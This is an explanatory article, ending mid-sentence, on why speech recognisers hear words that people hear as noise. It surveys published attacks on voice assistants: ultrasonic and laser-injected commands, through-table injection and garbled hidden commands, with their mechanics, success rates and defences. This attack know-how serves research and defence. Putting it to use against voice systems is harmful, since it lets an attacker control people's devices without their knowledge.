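# Why a speech recogniser can hear words where people hear noise

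## How an ear and a speech recogniser turn sound into words

A speech recogniser is a system that converts recorded sound into text. People use it to dictate, caption video and give spoken orders to phones and home assistants. Its text usually matches what a person would write down for ordinary speech, but for some sounds the two are completely different. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on recognisers, describes clips that a person hears as music, noise or silence but a recogniser transcribes as words an attacker chose. For example, people in a living room could hear a song while their home assistant receives an order to unlock the front door.

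A speech recogniser can find words in sound that people hear as noise even when both the recogniser and the listener's hearing are working normally. An ear and a recogniser each reduce the vibration of the air to a shorter description, and a brain or a neural network then works out words from that description. Engineers modelled the recogniser's description loosely on the ear's, and the loose match is good enough for ordinary speech.

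### What the ear passes on

The frequency of a sound is the number of vibrations per second, measured in hertz (Hz), and people hear it as pitch. Its level is measured in decibels (dB), and every increase of 20 dB is a tenfold increase in pressure. A young human ear responds to frequencies from 20 to 20,000 Hz, or roughly ten octaves (Sumner, Bergevin and colleagues, 2022, *WHAT MAKES HUMAN HEARING SPECIAL?*).

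Those two limits depend on how loud the sound is and who is listening. At each frequency, a listener has a threshold in quiet, the lowest level they can hear in a silent room. It is near 0 dB in the middle of the range and climbs steeply towards either end. *Sheep as a large animal model for hearing research*, a comparison across species, puts the greatest human sensitivity at about 2,000 to 4,000 Hz. In the listening tests of *Air-conducted ultrasound below the hearing threshold elicits functional changes*, fifteen people had a median threshold of 39.3 dB for a tone at 14,600 Hz, with 63 dB between the most and least sensitive listeners. At 26,400 Hz, well into what textbooks count as ultrasound, eight of the fifteen still reported a sound, at a median of 115.5 dB. At the low end, *SHOULD LIMIT VALUES BE SET FOR INFRASOUND CAUSED BY WIND TURBINES?* gives about 96 dB as the average threshold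 for a 10 Hz tone.

Sound shakes a membrane that runs along the cochlea, a coiled, fluid-filled tube in the inner ear. The membrane's thickness and stiffness change along its length, so each place on it vibrates most strongly at one frequency, with high frequencies near the eardrum and low ones at the far end. Nerve fibres along the membrane carry signals about the vibration at each place to the brain. *Audition*, a handbook chapter on hearing by McDermott (2018), describes the result as a bank of band-pass filters, each of which lets through one range of frequencies and blocks the rest. Neighbouring filters overlap, and their widths increase with frequency, from a few hundred hertz at the low end to a few thousand at the top. Measurements like these come from animals, because nobody has managed to record from a human auditory nerve. Researchers study human filters using listening tests and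 the faint echoes that the inner ear emits. From this evidence, Sumner and colleagues conclude that human filters are sharper than those of most other mammals.

The cochlea also compresses the range of sound levels. Audible sounds span about 100 dB, a factor of 100,000 in pressure, but the cochlea's response varies only by a factor of 10 to 100 over that span. According to McDermott, the usual approximation is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, which turns the factor of 100,000 into one of about 30. This compression makes the response to soft sounds large enough to detect while keeping loud sounds distinguishable from each other.

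Masking, in which one sound makes another inaudible, follows largely from the ear's filters. A listener detects a faint tone by the energy it adds to the filter tuned to its frequency. A loud sound that fills this filter can make the tone inaudible, while an equally loud sound several filters away may not. Suppose a scratching noise becomes audible at 10 dB in a quiet room, but only at 26 dB with a vacuum cleaner running. The vacuum cleaner has raised the threshold by 16 dB, and 26 dB is the masking threshold for the scratching. This threshold changes with the other sounds present, and engineers can calculate it moment by moment for a given recording. Hearing researchers also use masking to infer the ear's frequency selectivity. Moore (2007), in *Basic auditory processes involved in the analysis of speech sounds*, reviews these experiments and then uses the selectivity to derive the spectrum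 of a speech sound as the ear passes it on.

Each filter's output has a slow part and a fast part. The slow part is the envelope, the rise and fall in the sound's strength, most of it at fewer than ten cycles a second. The fast part is the fine structure, the rapid oscillation within the envelope. People can understand speech from only a little of this information. In a 1995 experiment that McDermott recounts, Shannon and colleagues split recorded speech into a few broad frequency bands, kept only the envelope of each band, and used it to control the loudness of a band of hissing noise. Four such bands were usually enough for people to understand the sentences. Ueda and Nakajima (2017), in *An acoustic key to eight languages/dialects*, later looked for the bands that matter most. Imitating the ear's full resolution over the range of speech, up to 7,000 Hz, takes about 20 bands, but when they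 analysed how the power of speech fluctuates in eight languages and dialects, they found the same four bands each time, with borders near 540, 1,700 and 3,300 Hz.

Whether people need the fine structure is less settled. Nerve fibres tend to fire at the peaks of a vibration, which physiologists call phase locking, and in most mammals they do so up to about 4,000 Hz. People become much worse at telling frequencies apart above about that frequency, which fits the idea that the brain uses the timing of this firing. McDermott calls this evidence circumstantial, because people also have little practice with such high notes.

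### How people pick out a voice

Four frequency bands are enough to understand one person speaking in a quiet room. When several people speak at once, their voices combine into a single sound wave at the ear, and any number of different sets of sounds could add up to that same wave. The brain has to use assumptions about what real sounds are like to choose among them.

Listeners use pitch to separate a voice from other sounds. A voiced sound, such as a vowel, has its energy at whole-number multiples of one base frequency. Components from unrelated sources rarely form such a series by chance, so listeners hear a series as one voice. *Pitch at the Cocktail Party* lists pitch among the most powerful cues for separating sounds. Listeners also use timing: they tend to hear components that start together as one sound, and experimenters can make one component stand out as a separate sound by starting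 it earlier or later than the rest.

Having two ears helps a listener follow speech in noise. The benefit is measured using the signal-to-noise ratio, which expresses in decibels how much stronger the wanted sound is than the rest. *The cocktail-party problem revisited* (Bronkhorst, 2015) reports that comparing the signals at the two ears is equivalent to raising this ratio by up to 4 dB. Moving the competing sources away from the target can lower the ratio a listener needs by up to 10 dB in all, partly because the head shadows one ear. At a party where speech and babble are about equally loud, such gains can decide whether a listener understands a sentence. However, location does rather little to help sort individual frequency components into voices. McDermott points out that listeners easily tell the instruments apart in an old mono recording, and he suggests that a separate location mostly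 makes a voice easier to follow once the brain has separated it.

Listeners also use expectation to fill in speech that noise has covered. Bronkhorst and his co-workers estimated how often they succeed. For a missing phoneme, the smallest sound unit that distinguishes words, the chance was about 50% in a real word and 20% in a nonsense word. For a missing word, it was 70 to 90% in a short everyday sentence and still about 50% in a meaningless sentence with a familiar grammatical structure, so grammar alone accounts for much of the restoration. Listeners need early exposure to a language to develop this skill. People who learned their second language after the age of 14 needed a signal-to-noise ratio 4 to 5 dB higher than native listeners did, which Bronkhorst equates with having three times as many competing talkers.

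Listeners fill in the sound they expect only when it is consistent with the sound that reaches their ears. They hear a tone continue through a burst of noise only if the burst is loud enough, in the right part of the spectrum, to have hidden the tone. If the burst is too weak there, they hear a gap.

### The recogniser's chain

A recogniser has plenty of built-in expectations about speech but much less of what else people use to recognise words. Abdullah and colleagues describe the classical chain of steps, which starts with a microphone and ends with a search through possible sentences. Most of the numbers here are for Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes its design.

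The microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals. Whisper works with 16,000 of these samples per second. A sampled signal can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, in this case 8,000 Hz, so a low-pass filter removes anything higher. This removes little of the speech, although a young listener can hear more than an octave above that limit. The filter also removes ultrasound, but if the microphone has already turned some of it into lower frequencies, those can pass through.

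Next, the software cuts the samples into frames short enough that a speech sound hardly changes within one. Whisper's frames last 25 milliseconds and start every 10 milliseconds. Each frame holds 400 samples and shares 240 of them with the next frame.

A Fourier transform then rewrites each frame as a sum of pure tones. It gives each tone a magnitude, which is the tone's strength, and a phase, which is the tone's position in its cycle. A frame of 400 samples yields 201 tones, spaced 40 Hz apart from 0 to 8,000 Hz. The recogniser keeps the magnitudes, which make up the frame's spectrum, and discards the phases.

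The fourth step pools the spectrum into mel bands. The mel scale spaces frequencies roughly as people hear pitch, and a common formula for it is

*m* = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + *f*/700),

with *f* in hertz. One mel covers about 0.6 Hz at the bottom of the scale and nearly 8 Hz at 8,000 Hz. *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024), which adapts Whisper to the analysis of stuttering, describes the pooling: a row of overlapping triangular filters, evenly spaced in mel, each of which adds up the energy beneath it. Whisper has 80 of them. By the formula above, the lowest triangles are about as narrow as the spacing of the tones, while one near the top spans some 500 Hz and merges about a dozen tones into one number.

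This only partly resembles the cochlea. The mel scale comes from judgements of pitch, whereas the bands that govern masking have their own scale, the Bark scale, as *On the Speech Properties and Feature Extraction Methods in Speech Emotion Recognition* notes. The triangular filters are also fixed, whereas the ear's filters broaden as a sound grows louder, and nerve fibres running from the brainstem to the cochlea can reduce its response.

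Finally, the software takes the logarithm of each band's energy, which roughly corresponds to the cochlea's compression. This produces the mel spectrogram, a table with one row per band and one column per frame. Because of the logarithm, when a strong sound and a weak one fall in the same cell, the strong one nearly determines the value. Bronkhorst describes the same effect in the ear. Adding a sound with a tenth of the stronger sound's energy changes the value by about 0.4 dB, but if the band is otherwise almost silent, the same weak sound can change it by tens of decibels.

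Older recognisers compressed the table once more. They treated the mel values of each frame as a curve, broke it down into cosine waves from coarse to fine, and kept only the coefficients of the coarse waves, usually 13. These cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs, record the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends on the position of the tongue and lips and so distinguishes one vowel from another. The discarded coefficients hold the fine ripple, including most of the evidence of the harmonic series. Discarding them helps the same word look alike in a man's voice and a child's, but it also removes one of the best cues people have for following a voice in a crowd.

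### From numbers to words

In the design that Abdullah and colleagues describe, a neural network takes in these features and gives each character a probability in every frame. A speaker stays on one sound for several frames, so taking the most likely character in each frame produces strings like "llo-ockk" for "lock". A decoder merges the repeats and searches for a probable sequence of words. The common method, beam search, keeps a few high-scoring partial transcripts, extends each and drops the weakest, so it can miss the transcript with the best overall score.

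Whisper joins the two stages more tightly. One network, the encoder, converts the mel spectrogram into an internal representation. A second, the decoder, writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the probability of the next token as

P(*yᵢ* | *y*₁ … *yᵢ*₋₁, *h*, *c*).

Here *yᵢ* is the next token, *y*₁ to *yᵢ*₋₁ are the tokens already written, *h* is the encoder's representation of the sound, and *c* is a short list of control tokens that specify things such as whether to transcribe or translate. Radford and colleagues call the decoder "an audio-conditional language model". They trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, and sometimes also gave it the preceding part of the transcript, hoping it would learn to use context to resolve unclear sounds.

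That is close to what Bronkhorst's listeners did with their missing words. But people fill in a missing sound only if something was loud enough to hide it, and the formula has no such condition. A network may or may not learn one from its training data. When *h* is clear, it determines the next word, but when *h* is weak, the earlier text can determine it instead, and the decoder may then write words that nobody spoke. Early Whisper models had a harmless version of this problem. They inserted plausible but almost always wrong speaker names, because many of the training transcripts included the speaker's name.

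Systems have since moved away from the classical chain at both ends. At the start, some models learn their own features. Wav2vec 2.0, which Radford and colleagues cite as the leading example in 2022, trains directly on raw audio, so training rather than an engineer determines which details to pool or cut. At the end, audio-language models feed the encoder's output to a general language model, which answers a question or carries out a request instead of merely transcribing. Such a model need not produce a transcript, and without one, a person has no text to compare with what was said.

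### Counting what is left

How much of a sound survives the hand-built steps? For one second of audio the count goes as follows.

| Stage | Numbers per second | Where the count comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 16,000 | sampling rate |
| Magnitudes, phases discarded | about 20,100 | 100 frames × 201 tones |
| Mel spectrogram | about 8,000 | 100 frames × 80 bands |
| Cepstral coefficients | about 1,300 | 100 frames × 13 coefficients |

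In the second row, the recogniser has more numbers than it started with, even though it has discarded every phase. This is because the frames overlap, so each sample contributes to two or three of them. With these extra numbers, discarding phase loses much less information than one would expect.

A toy example from *Phase Retrieval* (2015), a review of how to rebuild signals from magnitudes alone, shows why. The signal 1, 2, 3 is split so that the 1 falls in one frame and the 2 and 3 in the next. The magnitudes of a two-number frame are the sizes of the numbers' sum and difference, here 5 and 1. The signal 1, −2, −3 gives the same magnitudes in both frames, so they don't distinguish the two signals. An extra, overlapping frame that holds the first two numbers has magnitudes 3 and 1 for the first signal but 1 and 3 for the second. The overlap removes the ambiguity by tying the sign of one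 frame to that of its neighbour.

*STFT Phase Retrieval* (2015) proves the general result that, if frames overlap and the window that shapes them is nowhere zero, magnitudes alone determine almost every signal up to a "global phase". For a sound wave, this leaves only the choice between the wave and its upside-down copy. *Algorithmic Implementation of Multi-Window STFT Phase Retrieval* (2026) restates the result and adds that some real ambiguities always remain with a single window, so the result cannot be extended to every signal. The theorem also assumes a more finely sampled spectrum than the 201 tones counted here, and exact numbers without noise, so it does not strictly apply to a working recogniser. Even so, it makes discarded phase an unlikely explanation for most of the information lost from the sound.

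The pooling is a much better candidate. No continuous procedure can turn 16,000 independent numbers into 8,000 without giving some different inputs the same output, and every step from the frames to the logarithm is continuous. When all 8,000 entries of a mel spectrogram are fixed, the waveform can still vary in roughly 8,000 independent ways, so many waveforms share one description. With 13 cepstral coefficients per frame, it can vary in about 14,700 ways. A system with 128 bands would keep 12,800 numbers, which still leaves about 3,200. These counts don't measure how many of the variations a person would notice.

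Like a recogniser, a listener treats many different sounds as the same, but the two group sounds differently. McDermott and colleagues tested listeners with sound textures, such as rain, applause or a swarm of insects. Listeners heard three excerpts of one texture, two of them identical, and had to find the odd one out. They got worse as the excerpts got longer, although longer excerpts contain more differences to find. This is probably because the brain stores averages over time and discards the details, and over a long stretch the averages of two recordings of rain come out the same.

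### Two ways to diverge

Good scores on speech do not reveal this difference. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. On LibriSpeech, a standard collection of English read aloud, Radford and colleagues put the best system of 2022 at 1.4%, against a published human figure of 5.8%. On other recordings, models trained on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as a person. Radford and colleagues suspect that the LibriSpeech test measures different skills in people and machines, because the machines have been trained on similar recordings and the people have not. Whisper's broader training brought it much closer to human performance across recordings. But these are all recordings of people talking, and a recogniser can match people on every one of them while relying on different features of the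 sound.

Ears and recognisers differ in two ways. The first is that a recogniser discards some of the information people use, so two sounds that a person can easily tell apart can have nearly the same description in the recogniser. A system that keeps only 13 cepstral coefficients loses fine pitch detail. A single mel spectrogram does not record differences between the sounds reaching each ear, although a device with several microphones can use direction before it computes one. An attacker can therefore distort a spoken command so that people can't understand it but the recogniser's description barely changes. The lost information also puts the recogniser at a disadvantage in a crowded room, where people rely on these cues.

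Conversely, a recogniser keeps some detail that people cannot hear, so two sounds that a listener cannot tell apart can have different mel spectrograms. The mel spectrogram has no masking threshold and no threshold in quiet. A faint sound that a louder one makes inaudible still changes the spectrogram's values, by a fraction of a decibel in a frequency band that already has a lot of energy and by much more in a band that has little. Whether the change matters depends on the network, which training can make very sensitive to small changes of one kind and insensitive to large changes of another.

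## Ultrasound that a microphone turns into speech

A recogniser works from the microphone's voltage, which can contain frequencies that were never in the air. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) at Zhejiang University used this effect to give commands to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They played ultrasound at phones, tablets, laptops, a smart speaker and a car. The air carried no sound in the range of speech, but the devices recorded ordinary words, and nearly all the devices transcribed them correctly.

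### How squaring creates a tone

An ideal microphone is linear. If the pressure doubles, the voltage doubles, and a tone at 30,000 Hz comes out as a tone at 30,000 Hz and nothing else. The low-pass filter further along would then remove it. Real microphones and their amplifiers depart slightly from this rule, and Zhang and colleagues model the departure with one extra term:

output = *A* · *s* + *B* · *s*²

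Here *s* is the sound pressure, *A* is the ordinary gain and *B* is a small number that depends on the hardware. Doubling the pressure doubles the first term but quadruples the second, so the second matters only when the sound is strong.

Suppose two equally strong tones reach the microphone, one at 30,000 Hz and one at 31,000 Hz. Write them as cos *a* and cos *b*, where *a* and *b* grow with time at the two rates. Squaring their sum gives

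(cos *a* + cos *b*)² = 1 + ½ cos 2*a* + ½ cos 2*b* + cos(*a* + *b*) + cos(*b* − *a*).

The 1 is a steady voltage. The next three terms are tones at 60,000, 62,000 and 61,000 Hz. The last term is a tone at 1,000 Hz, well within the range of speech, although the sound in the air had no frequencies below 30,000 Hz.

You can also see this without trigonometry. The two tones drift in and out of step 1,000 times a second, so their sum swells and fades at that rate. In a linear device, the positive and negative halves of each rapid oscillation cancel on average, so the swelling produces nothing at low frequencies. Squaring makes both halves positive, so the average rises and falls with the swelling.

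The low-pass filter comes after the microphone and amplifier, just before the converter that takes the samples. It removes the two original tones and the three near 60,000 Hz. It lets the 1,000 Hz tone through because it passes low frequencies, and by this point the tone is a voltage like the one a real whistle would produce.

Speech is a mixture of many tones, and the same arithmetic applies to all of them together. If the strength of an ultrasonic tone varies as 1 + *v*, where *v* is the waveform of a spoken command, the squared term leaves a low-frequency voltage proportional to 1 + 2*v* + *v*². The recording therefore contains the command and a weaker, distorted by-product, *v*². To test how much this distortion matters, Zhang and colleagues recorded the word "Hey" on a phone twice, once from ordinary sound and once from ultrasound, and compared each recording's cepstral coefficients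 with those of the original. The ordinary recording scored 3.1 on their measure of distortion, and the ultrasonic one scored 7.6. They considered any score below 8 good enough for a recogniser, so the ultrasonic recording only just passed.

### Which devices responded

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested seven recognisers on sixteen kinds of device, in an office with about 55 dB of background noise. The commands were short, such as "turn on airplane mode" or an order to call a number. A trial counted as a success only if every word of the transcript was right. These are the greatest distances they measured for ten of the devices.

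| Device | Recogniser | Command transcribed | Wake word accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | Siri | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | Alexa | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | Siri | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Nexus 7 tablet | Google Now | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| ThinkPad T440p laptop | Cortana | 58 cm | 8 cm |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | S Voice | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | Siri | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | built into the car | 10 cm | not applicable |
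| iPhone 6s | Siri | 4 cm | 12 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Siri | never | 2 cm |

Five of these devices run Siri, yet the maximum distance for commands ranges from 175 cm down to zero, so most of the variation must come from the microphones and circuits. The recogniser also makes some difference. On one iPhone SE, Siri transcribed commands from up to 30 cm away and Google Chrome's voice search from up to 16 cm.

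With the Apple Watch 20 cm from the loudspeaker, Zhang and colleagues tried three commands in five languages, ten times each. Averaged across languages, the commands succeeded 96, 98 and 100% of the time. Background noise reduced the success rate, as it would for a real voice. The watch transcribed "turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise, 80% of the time in café noise and 30% of the time in street noise. The shorter "Hey Siri" still worked 90% of the time in the street. On phones, the wake word partly blocked the attack because Siri responded only to voices similar to the phone owner's, but 35 of 89 synthetic voices were similar enough to activate it.

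Zhang and colleagues treat everything above 20,000 Hz as beyond human hearing, but their loudspeaker produced 125 dB at 10 cm, loud enough for some listeners in the tests described earlier to hear a tone at 26,400 Hz. Somebody leaning over the loudspeaker might have noticed a faint, very high tone, though probably not words. A metre away, the level would have been about 20 dB lower.

### Why more range makes the command audible

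The squared term also explains why the distances are so short. Doubling the distance from a small source halves the sound pressure, so a real voice becomes 6 dB weaker in the recording. Speech made by squaring depends on the square of the pressure, so it becomes 12 dB weaker. Air also absorbs ultrasound more than it absorbs speech, which adds to the loss.

An attacker could compensate with a stronger signal, but loudspeakers are not perfectly linear either. Doubling the range takes at least 6 dB more ultrasound, and each 6 dB increase raises the speech created by the loudspeaker's own squaring by 12 dB. At some point, that speech becomes audible. Song and Mittal (2017), in a poster titled *Inaudible Voice Commands*, reached an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from 2 to 3 metres away. According to Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, a longer paper with the same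 main title, the sound used to reach that range was partly audible.

Roy and colleagues reduced the leakage by dividing the signal among 61 small loudspeakers, so that no single loudspeaker carries enough of the command to recreate it by squaring. The leaked sound is mostly a rumble below 50 Hz, where human hearing is poor, and the full command forms only inside the microphone. Dividing the speech lowered the leaked sound from almost 5 dB above the threshold of hearing to between 5 and 10 dB below it.

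They tested the array with 984 commands to an Echo and 200 to phones, with everyday noises playing in the background. On average, half of the wake words still worked at 7.3 metres, and the longest distances were 8.2 metres for Siri and 9.1 metres for Samsung's S Voice. The attack also worked from outside a house with open windows, but failed when the doors and windows were closed.

Roy and colleagues attribute their limited range to the power of their amplifier and expect more loudspeakers to extend it, but it is unclear by how much. They cite research suggesting that air responds non-linearly to strong ultrasound, and they ask whether the human ear does too. If either effect is large enough, the air or the ear would make a sufficiently strong signal audible, and a better loudspeaker would not prevent that.

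### Light instead of ultrasound

Microphones also respond to light. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) varied the brightness of a laser beam in step with the waveform of a spoken command and aimed it at the microphone openings of seventeen voice-controlled systems, including smart speakers, phones and a thermostat. All of them accepted commands at close range. A Google Home and an Echo Plus still accepted them at 110 metres, the full length of the test corridor. Closed glass windows did not stop the beam. The limit for phones was 5 to 10 metres, even with a stronger laser.

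To find out why microphones respond to light, the researchers opened one and lit its parts separately. Light on the chip that reads the membrane's movement produced a strong signal, because light creates a current in a semiconductor. When they covered the chip with opaque resin, that signal vanished, but light on the membrane still produced one, probably by making it vibrate. In both cases the voltage follows the brightness without any squaring, so the recording has no *v*² by-product. However, the attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, which ultrasound in a room may not require.

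### Phones released since

Zhang and colleagues tested devices that are now about a decade old, but at least one form of the effect still works on newer phones. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent ultrasonic commands through a table top to six phones, including an iPhone 13 and two 2024 models, the Samsung Galaxy S24 and the Huawei Mate X6. The vibration passes from the table into the air beside the phone and reaches the microphone, where squaring recovers the speech as before. Across the phones, the median success rate was above 89.8% for waking the assistant and above 82.8% for whole commands, such as "turn on camera".

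Getting speech through a table is difficult because different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which distorts the command. Liu and colleagues corrected for this in advance. An older method without the correction woke the assistants at a median rate of no more than 74%. Both methods worked every time up to 55 cm, and the corrected one still succeeded half the time at 113 to 158 cm, depending on the table's material. The corrected method worked much less well through thicker boards, and only about a third of attempts succeeded through 20 mm of wood.

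These results show that microphones in recent phones still turn ultrasound into speech. They are weaker evidence that a stranger in the same room could exploit this, because the method requires a transmitter fixed under the table beforehand and a recording of the owner's voice. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also ran the original airborne attack from 50 cm, and it became less successful as they put larger objects in the way. They did not test smart speakers.

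### Stopping the ultrasound

A filter is safest in front of the microphone and its amplifier, because the unwanted speech arises inside them. In *MetaGuardian*, Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) built such a filter as a small plastic cover with no electronics. Air in its hollow chambers resonates at ultrasonic frequencies and absorbs the sound's energy. A single chamber covers a band only 1,000 to 2,000 Hz wide, so a conventional design would need about thirteen to block everything from 16,000 to 40,000 Hz. Ning and colleagues needed only three, in less than a cubic centimetre, because they placed the chambers close enough to affect each other. On nine devices, the cover blocked every attempt with three ultrasonic methods, at the distances for which earlier studies had found those methods effective. A stronger source might still get through. The recogniser loses no speech information, because a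 system like Whisper uses nothing above 8,000 Hz. The cover's opaque material also blocks lasers.

An electrical filter between the microphone and the amplifier would be less certain to work. Ning and colleagues attribute most of the squaring to the amplifier, and if they are right, such a filter could help. But Zhang and colleagues measured the output of two kinds of microphone before it reached the separate amplifier, and the new tone was already there. They proposed using a microphone that does not pick up ultrasound, and cite the iPhone 6 Plus as an example. The later iPhone 7 Plus accepted ultrasonic commands from 18 cm, so if Apple had found a remedy, it did not use it in every later model.

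Liu and colleagues use the squaring for defence. Their phone constantly plays a weak high-frequency signal. When an ultrasonic command arrives, the two mix in the microphone and produce noise at speech frequencies, which garbles the command. This blocked more than 98% of attempts with each of three methods and did not interfere with ordinary spoken commands. The drawback is that children may hear the protective signal. Liu and colleagues call its centre frequency of 18,000 Hz inaudible, but Zhang and colleagues avoided the range from 18,000 to 20,000 Hz in their attack because children can hear it.

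### Finding the traces in a recording

Software can look for the by-product *v*². Zhang and colleagues made the first attempt with a small classifier, which separated ultrasonic from ordinary recordings of "Hey Siri" without error. However, they tested it on only fourteen clips, all of synthetic voices.

Roy and colleagues worked out where the by-product should appear. Each harmonic of a voice is a narrow band, about 20 Hz wide. Squaring creates a tone at the difference between any two frequencies, and two frequencies within the same band differ by less than 20 Hz. An ultrasonic command therefore leaves energy below 20 Hz that rises and falls with the voice, whereas a person speaking produces almost none there. Measuring this energy alone was unreliable, because fans, air conditioners and wind produce energy in the same range. Their detector therefore also checks whether the low-frequency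 energy varies with the voice. A third clue is that the waveform's upward peaks are larger than its downward ones, because a square is never negative.

An attacker who knows this can add low-frequency noise to hide the match, but that increases the energy in a range that should be nearly empty. Roy and colleagues tried 4,000 such disguises while designing the detector. In the final tests, 98% of its alarms were correct and it caught 99% of the attacks, although the paper's introduction gives 97% and 98%. Deliberately added noise made little difference. Roy and colleagues do not claim to have proved that every disguise will fail.

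These figures look less encouraging for everyday use. The recordings contained 5 hours of genuine commands and 7 hours of attacks. If the test clips were split in the same proportion, the detector wrongly flagged about 3 or 4 of every 100 genuine commands. At that rate, a household that gives twenty commands a day would have one refused every day or two, even though most homes would face no attacks.

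Another method compares the sound levels at several microphones on the same device. Ultrasound fades faster than speech as it travels, so its level differs more from one microphone to the next. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) reports that EarArray, a detector of this type, scored 99.0% for recognising an attack and 97.89% for finding its direction. Roy and colleagues had considered a similar test and rejected it, partly because they could even out the levels with two ultrasonic beams from opposite sides. Ning and colleagues raise practical objections to software detectors in general. They say that microphones differ so much that a detector tuned on one model often fails on another, and that many smart speakers do not give outside software access to the audio, so only the manufacturer could install a detector.

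None of these detectors relies on the words in the command. Roy and colleagues also considered reconstructing the clean speech *v* from a suspicious recording and checking whether the recogniser transcribed it differently. They dropped the idea because a recogniser that already transcribes a command correctly will produce the same text from a cleaner version. Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, transcribed the ultrasonic words in their recordings about as accurately as spoken ones. The recogniser transcribes what is in the recording, and a person who played it back would hear the command too. People in the room don't hear the command because the microphone added speech that the air did not carry, so training the recogniser to transcribe more accurately would not protect it.

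## Garbled commands that a recogniser understood: the 2016 experiments and their retest

Unlike ultrasonic commands, garbled commands are audible, and a recording of one plays back as the same crackle or hiss that people in the room heard. Yet in experiments from 2015 and 2016, phones and an open-source recogniser transcribed such sounds as commands. The experimenters thought this happened because a sound can keep nearly everything a recogniser measures while losing much of what people listen for. In 2022, two psychologists retested human listeners and found that they can make out more of the garbled speech than the earlier experiments had suggested.

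### Keeping what the recogniser measures

Internet users had noticed that Google's voice assistant often mistook the words "cocaine noodles" for its wake phrase, "OK Google". In *Cocaine Noodles*, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015) asked whether a sound could wake a phone without sounding like words at all. In one of their examples, a lift's loudspeaker plays an odd noise, a passenger ignores it, and the phone in the passenger's pocket opens a harmful web page.

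In the 2016 experiments, researchers reduced a recording of a spoken command to cepstral coefficients, which record only the broad shape of the spectrum, and then turned these numbers back into sound. The coefficients don't specify the fine detail, so the reconstruction fills it in with noise. A recogniser that computes coefficients from the new sound gets much the same numbers as it would from the original.

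A listener, however, loses several cues. Noise has no base frequency, so the sentence loses its pitch and melody. The exact timing of the vibrations disappears too. Vaidya and colleagues also used a coarser description of the sound than they needed to, which blurs quick events such as the burst of a "k".

However, people should still be able to understand speech that has lost its pitch and timing. Shannon's listeners usually understood speech made from four bands of noise, and 13 coefficients describe a spectrum in more detail than four bands do. An attacker therefore has to keep removing detail until people can't understand the command, and hope that the recogniser still can.

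Vaidya and colleagues searched hard for sounds that worked. Two of them listened to about 500 candidates each and picked out 105. The team then narrowed these down using paid listeners on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online jobs, favouring clips that the listeners found difficult. All the selected clips worked on the team's one test phone from about 30 cm away in a fairly quiet room.

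To measure how much people understood, the researchers counted the phonemes that each listener got wrong, left out or added, and divided by the number of phonemes in the command. A perfect transcription scores 0, and a score of 1 means as many mistakes as phonemes. For a clear recording of "OK Google", more than 95% of listeners scored 0. For the garbled version, the median score was 1, with answers such as "cookie coo coo", "I can't go back" and "Seek approval". More listeners recognised a garbled command to open Facebook than one to open xkcd, a much less popular site, so guessing helped. These results prove that such sounds exist, but they don't show how often garbling a command would hide it from people, because the researchers chose the clips partly for being hard to understand.

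### Phones and paid listeners

Vaidya and his co-workers then joined a group at Berkeley for a larger study, *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016). The researchers first repeated the same method under harder conditions. In this black-box test, they could play sounds to the recogniser and read its transcripts, but knew nothing of its internal workings. They placed two phones with Google's recogniser about three metres from the loudspeakers. In the background they played recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping centre and an applauding audience, 15 dB weaker than the commands.

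The human listeners were again Mechanical Turk workers, who earned a bonus for each correct transcription and could replay a clip as often as they liked. No worker heard both the normal and the garbled version of a command. Four of the researchers then judged whether each transcription meant the same as the command, without knowing which version the worker had heard.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, garbled | People, normal | People, garbled |
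|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |
| All three | 85% | 60% | 81% | 41% |

Garbling made the commands harder for both phones and people to understand. It halved people's success rate but cut the phones' by less than a third. These averages include "Call 911", which failed as an attack because nearly every listener understood it and the phones got it wrong in most attempts. Without it, the phones transcribed 70% of the garbled commands and people understood 24%.

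Carlini and colleagues had believed their garbled "Call 911" was unintelligible. They blamed their mistake on the difficulty of judging a clip when you already know its words. This is odd, because knowing the words normally makes a garbled clip sound clearer, so they should have rejected this one as too easy to understand. They also suggested, more convincingly, that the listeners, who were all American, knew the phrase "call 911" so well that a few fragments may have been enough for them to recognise it.

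The best result, for "OK Google", is also a special case because manufacturers tune their recognisers to detect their own wake phrases, which lets an attacker distort those phrases further than other words. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, left wake phrases out of their tests for this reason. Among the ordinary commands in the black-box test, only "Turn on airplane mode" was harder for people than for phones, which transcribed it in 18 of 40 attempts.

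### A command built for one recogniser

For their second attack, Carlini and colleagues used Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose every parameter they could read. This made it a white-box test. Sphinx recognises words with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats speech as a path through a chain of states. The states are "hidden" because only the sound they produce can be observed. Each state stands for part of a phoneme, and a phoneme has three of them. In every frame, the model is in one state, which produces features typical of that part of the phoneme, and then it either stays there or moves on. The probability of a path *s*₁ … *s*_T together with the features *x*₁ … *x*_T is

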